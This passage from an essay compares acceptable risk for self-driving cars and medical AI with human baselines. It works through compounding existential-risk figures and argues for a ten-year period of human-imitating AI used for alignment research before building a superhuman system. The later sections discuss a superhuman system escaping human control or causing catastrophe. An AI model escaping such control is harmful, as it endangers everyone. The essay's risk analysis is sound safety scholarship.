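Without an official number, public opinion is one possible source of a standard. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. They showed some participants a series of death rates for human drivers and others the same rates for self-driving cars, then asked how acceptable each rate was. Fewer people accepted a given rate for self-driving cars than for human drivers. For the same share of people to accept the risk, self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. Half of the participants wanted a risk about 100 times lower than the current one.

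In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey in South Korea and found an average ratio of 5.5 for deaths, compared with 4.7 in the Chinese data. The ratios for injuries were lower, at 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China. Waymo's reported 82% reduction in injury crashes makes its cars more than five times as safe as the human benchmark, which would satisfy both injury ratios.

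People may state stricter limits in a survey than they tolerate in practice. Half of the Korean participants accepted one death per 100,000 people a year from human driving, but the real rate was about eight times as high. In China the gap was about 90-fold. People in both countries still use the roads, so the ratio between the limits they set for machines and for human drivers is probably more informative than the absolute limits.

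In another study, Liu and colleagues told 292 students that either a taxi driver or a self-driving car had the average safety of all human drivers. The students found the car's risk less acceptable, more because they trusted its driving less than because they were afraid. They may not have believed that the two were equally safe. Another possible explanation is that people compare a self-driving car with their own driving. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) reviews evidence that most drivers consider themselves better than average, so a car that only matches the average seems less safe to them than driving themselves.

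Results from medicine are mixed. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, 44 staff members of a Danish radiology department would accept an average error rate of 11.3% from people reading knee scans but only 6.8% from AI. About 30% of the dermatologists in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* said an AI should match the best dermatologist. But in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, patients cared far more about the error rate and whether the result was checked than about whether a person or an AI made the decision. The preference for people may therefore be weaker when patients have to weigh it against accuracy.

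Some reasons for a stricter standard would still hold for someone who knew the machine well and believed its safety record. Two women in *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* pointed out that an AI's errors could be systematic and therefore catastrophic, whereas a single radiologist who misses a few cancers does limited damage. Most of the women also forgave radiologists more readily because humans make mistakes. That is understandable, but a missed cancer does the patient the same harm whether a radiologist or an AI missed it.

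Lack of consent is a good reason to require a machine to be safer than humans when it creates a new risk or moves one onto new people. Unlike passengers, who choose to get into a driverless taxi, pedestrians can't choose whether to share the street with it. Nobody could get everyone's consent to a risk to civilization, least of all from people who aren't born yet. But nobody consented to the present risk of nuclear war either, so lack of consent is a weaker objection to a machine that only takes over an existing risk.

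Many drivers are more careful because they fear losing their licence or going to prison for dangerous driving. A company that pays for only part of the harm its machines do has less reason to take care, but a stricter standard can make up for that. Courts could not impose liability after a disaster that ended civilization, so rules would have to prevent the disaster.

Irreversibility matters for a similar reason. After a fatal collision, engineers can work out what went wrong and change every van in the fleet, but nobody would be left to learn from human extinction. Unfamiliarity by itself is a poor reason for a stricter standard, though it often comes with a lack of evidence. A regulator could reasonably require a wide safety margin at first and reduce it as a machine builds up a record.

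Surveys suggest that the public wants the risk of catastrophe to be very low. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians, 94% of whom expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. An irreversible disaster is just as permanent if people cause it without AI, so the same attitude seems to require a stricter standard for people too.

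### When the human rate is too high

Even a perfect record of matching people might leave civilization in serious danger. Ord's one in six per century is an individual judgement, but it is useful for showing what happens when risk stays at that level. If the risk is the same every year, the yearly figure p satisfies

$$(1-p)^{100} = \frac{5}{6},$$

which gives p = 0.18%. The chance of a disaster within t years is then 1 − (1 − p)<sup>t</sup>, and for any constant p above zero it approaches certainty as t grows. At 0.18% a year, it reaches one half after about 380 years.

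More than half of Ord's total comes from AI, which arguably doesn't belong in a human baseline. Without AI, and assuming the risks are independent, the total is about 7.4% per century, or 0.077% a year. That doesn't change the long-run result. The table shows the chance of disaster at several constant yearly rates.

| Risk per year | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Within 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
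| 0.18% (Ord's total) | 17% | 84% | Nearly certain |
| 0.077% (without AI) | 7.4% | 54% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

A civilization has to keep reducing its risk to have a real chance of lasting. If the risk of disaster were one in six this century and halved in every century after that, the civilization would have about a 70% chance of never suffering one.

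Better AI safety alone would not make civilization safe enough. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated that if AI advanced rapidly, it would account for about two-thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century. About a third of the risk would therefore remain even if AI were perfectly safe, and an imitator that behaves exactly as people do would not reduce it.

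Someone who favours an equal exchange can answer that rejecting the imitator would leave the risk there as well. This is a good answer for a single job, but it is less convincing when imitators take over a large share of the world's work, because a fixed copy doesn't improve and people sometimes do. In 1966 the United States had about 5.5 road deaths per 100 million miles, five times the rate in 2025. Safer cars and roads account for much of the fall, but people also became more likely to wear seat belts and less likely to drive drunk. If society had handed the driving to perfect copies of the drivers of 1966, it would have kept their habits until somebody replaced the copies.

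### Ten years of imitators

Human-level risk might still be acceptable for a limited time if the imitators help to produce something safer. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) made an early version of this proposal in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They thought imitation was unlikely to compete with other methods in the long term, because experts would have to supply the data, much of their thinking wouldn't show in their actions, and even a perfect imitator can perform only as well as its source. But they suggested that imitators could be a "stepping stone", working as "research assistants" on better ways to make AI do what people intend. They also set a modest standard for trusting a new system, which was that it should be more aligned with people's intentions than the systems already in use.

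Whether this is a good plan depends on the alternative. Suppose a company could build a superhuman system in two years, with a 10% chance that it causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that a figure like 10% can be shorthand inside AI companies for enormous uncertainty, though almost nobody would tolerate that risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. It also reports that Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies build it without more robust alignment.

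The other plan is to use imitators for ten years and then build the superhuman system. Assume that the world faces Ord's full risk of 0.18% a year until then, and that the remaining risk is negligible once the system works safely.

| Plan | Risk while waiting | Risk from the superhuman system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build after two years | 0.4% | 10% | 10.3% |
| Ten years of imitators, and the research succeeds | 1.8% | 1% | 2.8% |
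| Ten years of imitators, and the research achieves nothing | 1.8% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Fifty years of imitators, and the research succeeds | 8.7% | 1% | 9.6% |

The ten-year plan is safer than building after two years if the research lowers the final risk from 10% to below 8.7%. If the research could lower it to 1%, waiting up to about 54 years would be worthwhile. With the lower baseline that leaves out AI, waiting adds less than half as much risk. These figures count only the chance of disaster, not the people whom a superhuman system might have cured of diseases in the meantime.

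About 80% of the Australians in Noetel's survey supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Even if we add Ord's full yearly rate for the delay, the total risk falls to 2.3%. A majority also supported delays of 50 years. Such a delay would raise the total to 9.2% at Ord's full rate, but lower it slightly, to 4.3%, at the rate without AI. Whether a long delay makes sense therefore depends on how dangerous the world is without advanced AI, which is among the quantities experts disagree about most.

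A rival could undermine the plan by not waiting. If there is an even chance that another company builds the superhuman system after two years anyway, the total risk of the successful ten-year plan rises from 2.8% to about 6.6%. That is still lower than 10.3%, but it removes about half of the plan's benefit. The imitators could also speed up dangerous research along with safety research, since both use the same skills.

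If fast copies finished ten years of research in three, the world would spend less time exposed to wars and pandemics, and the risk while waiting would fall to about 0.5%. Speed wouldn't reduce the risk from the imitators' own work, because they would make the same number of dangerous decisions in less time. The models that companies use for research today have also gone through reinforcement learning, so it isn't clear that their risk is at the human level.

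The plan also needs an end date, or at least a test for when to stop. Ten years at Ord's rate carries a 1.8% risk, but a company that kept extending the plan for a century would face the full one-in-six risk.
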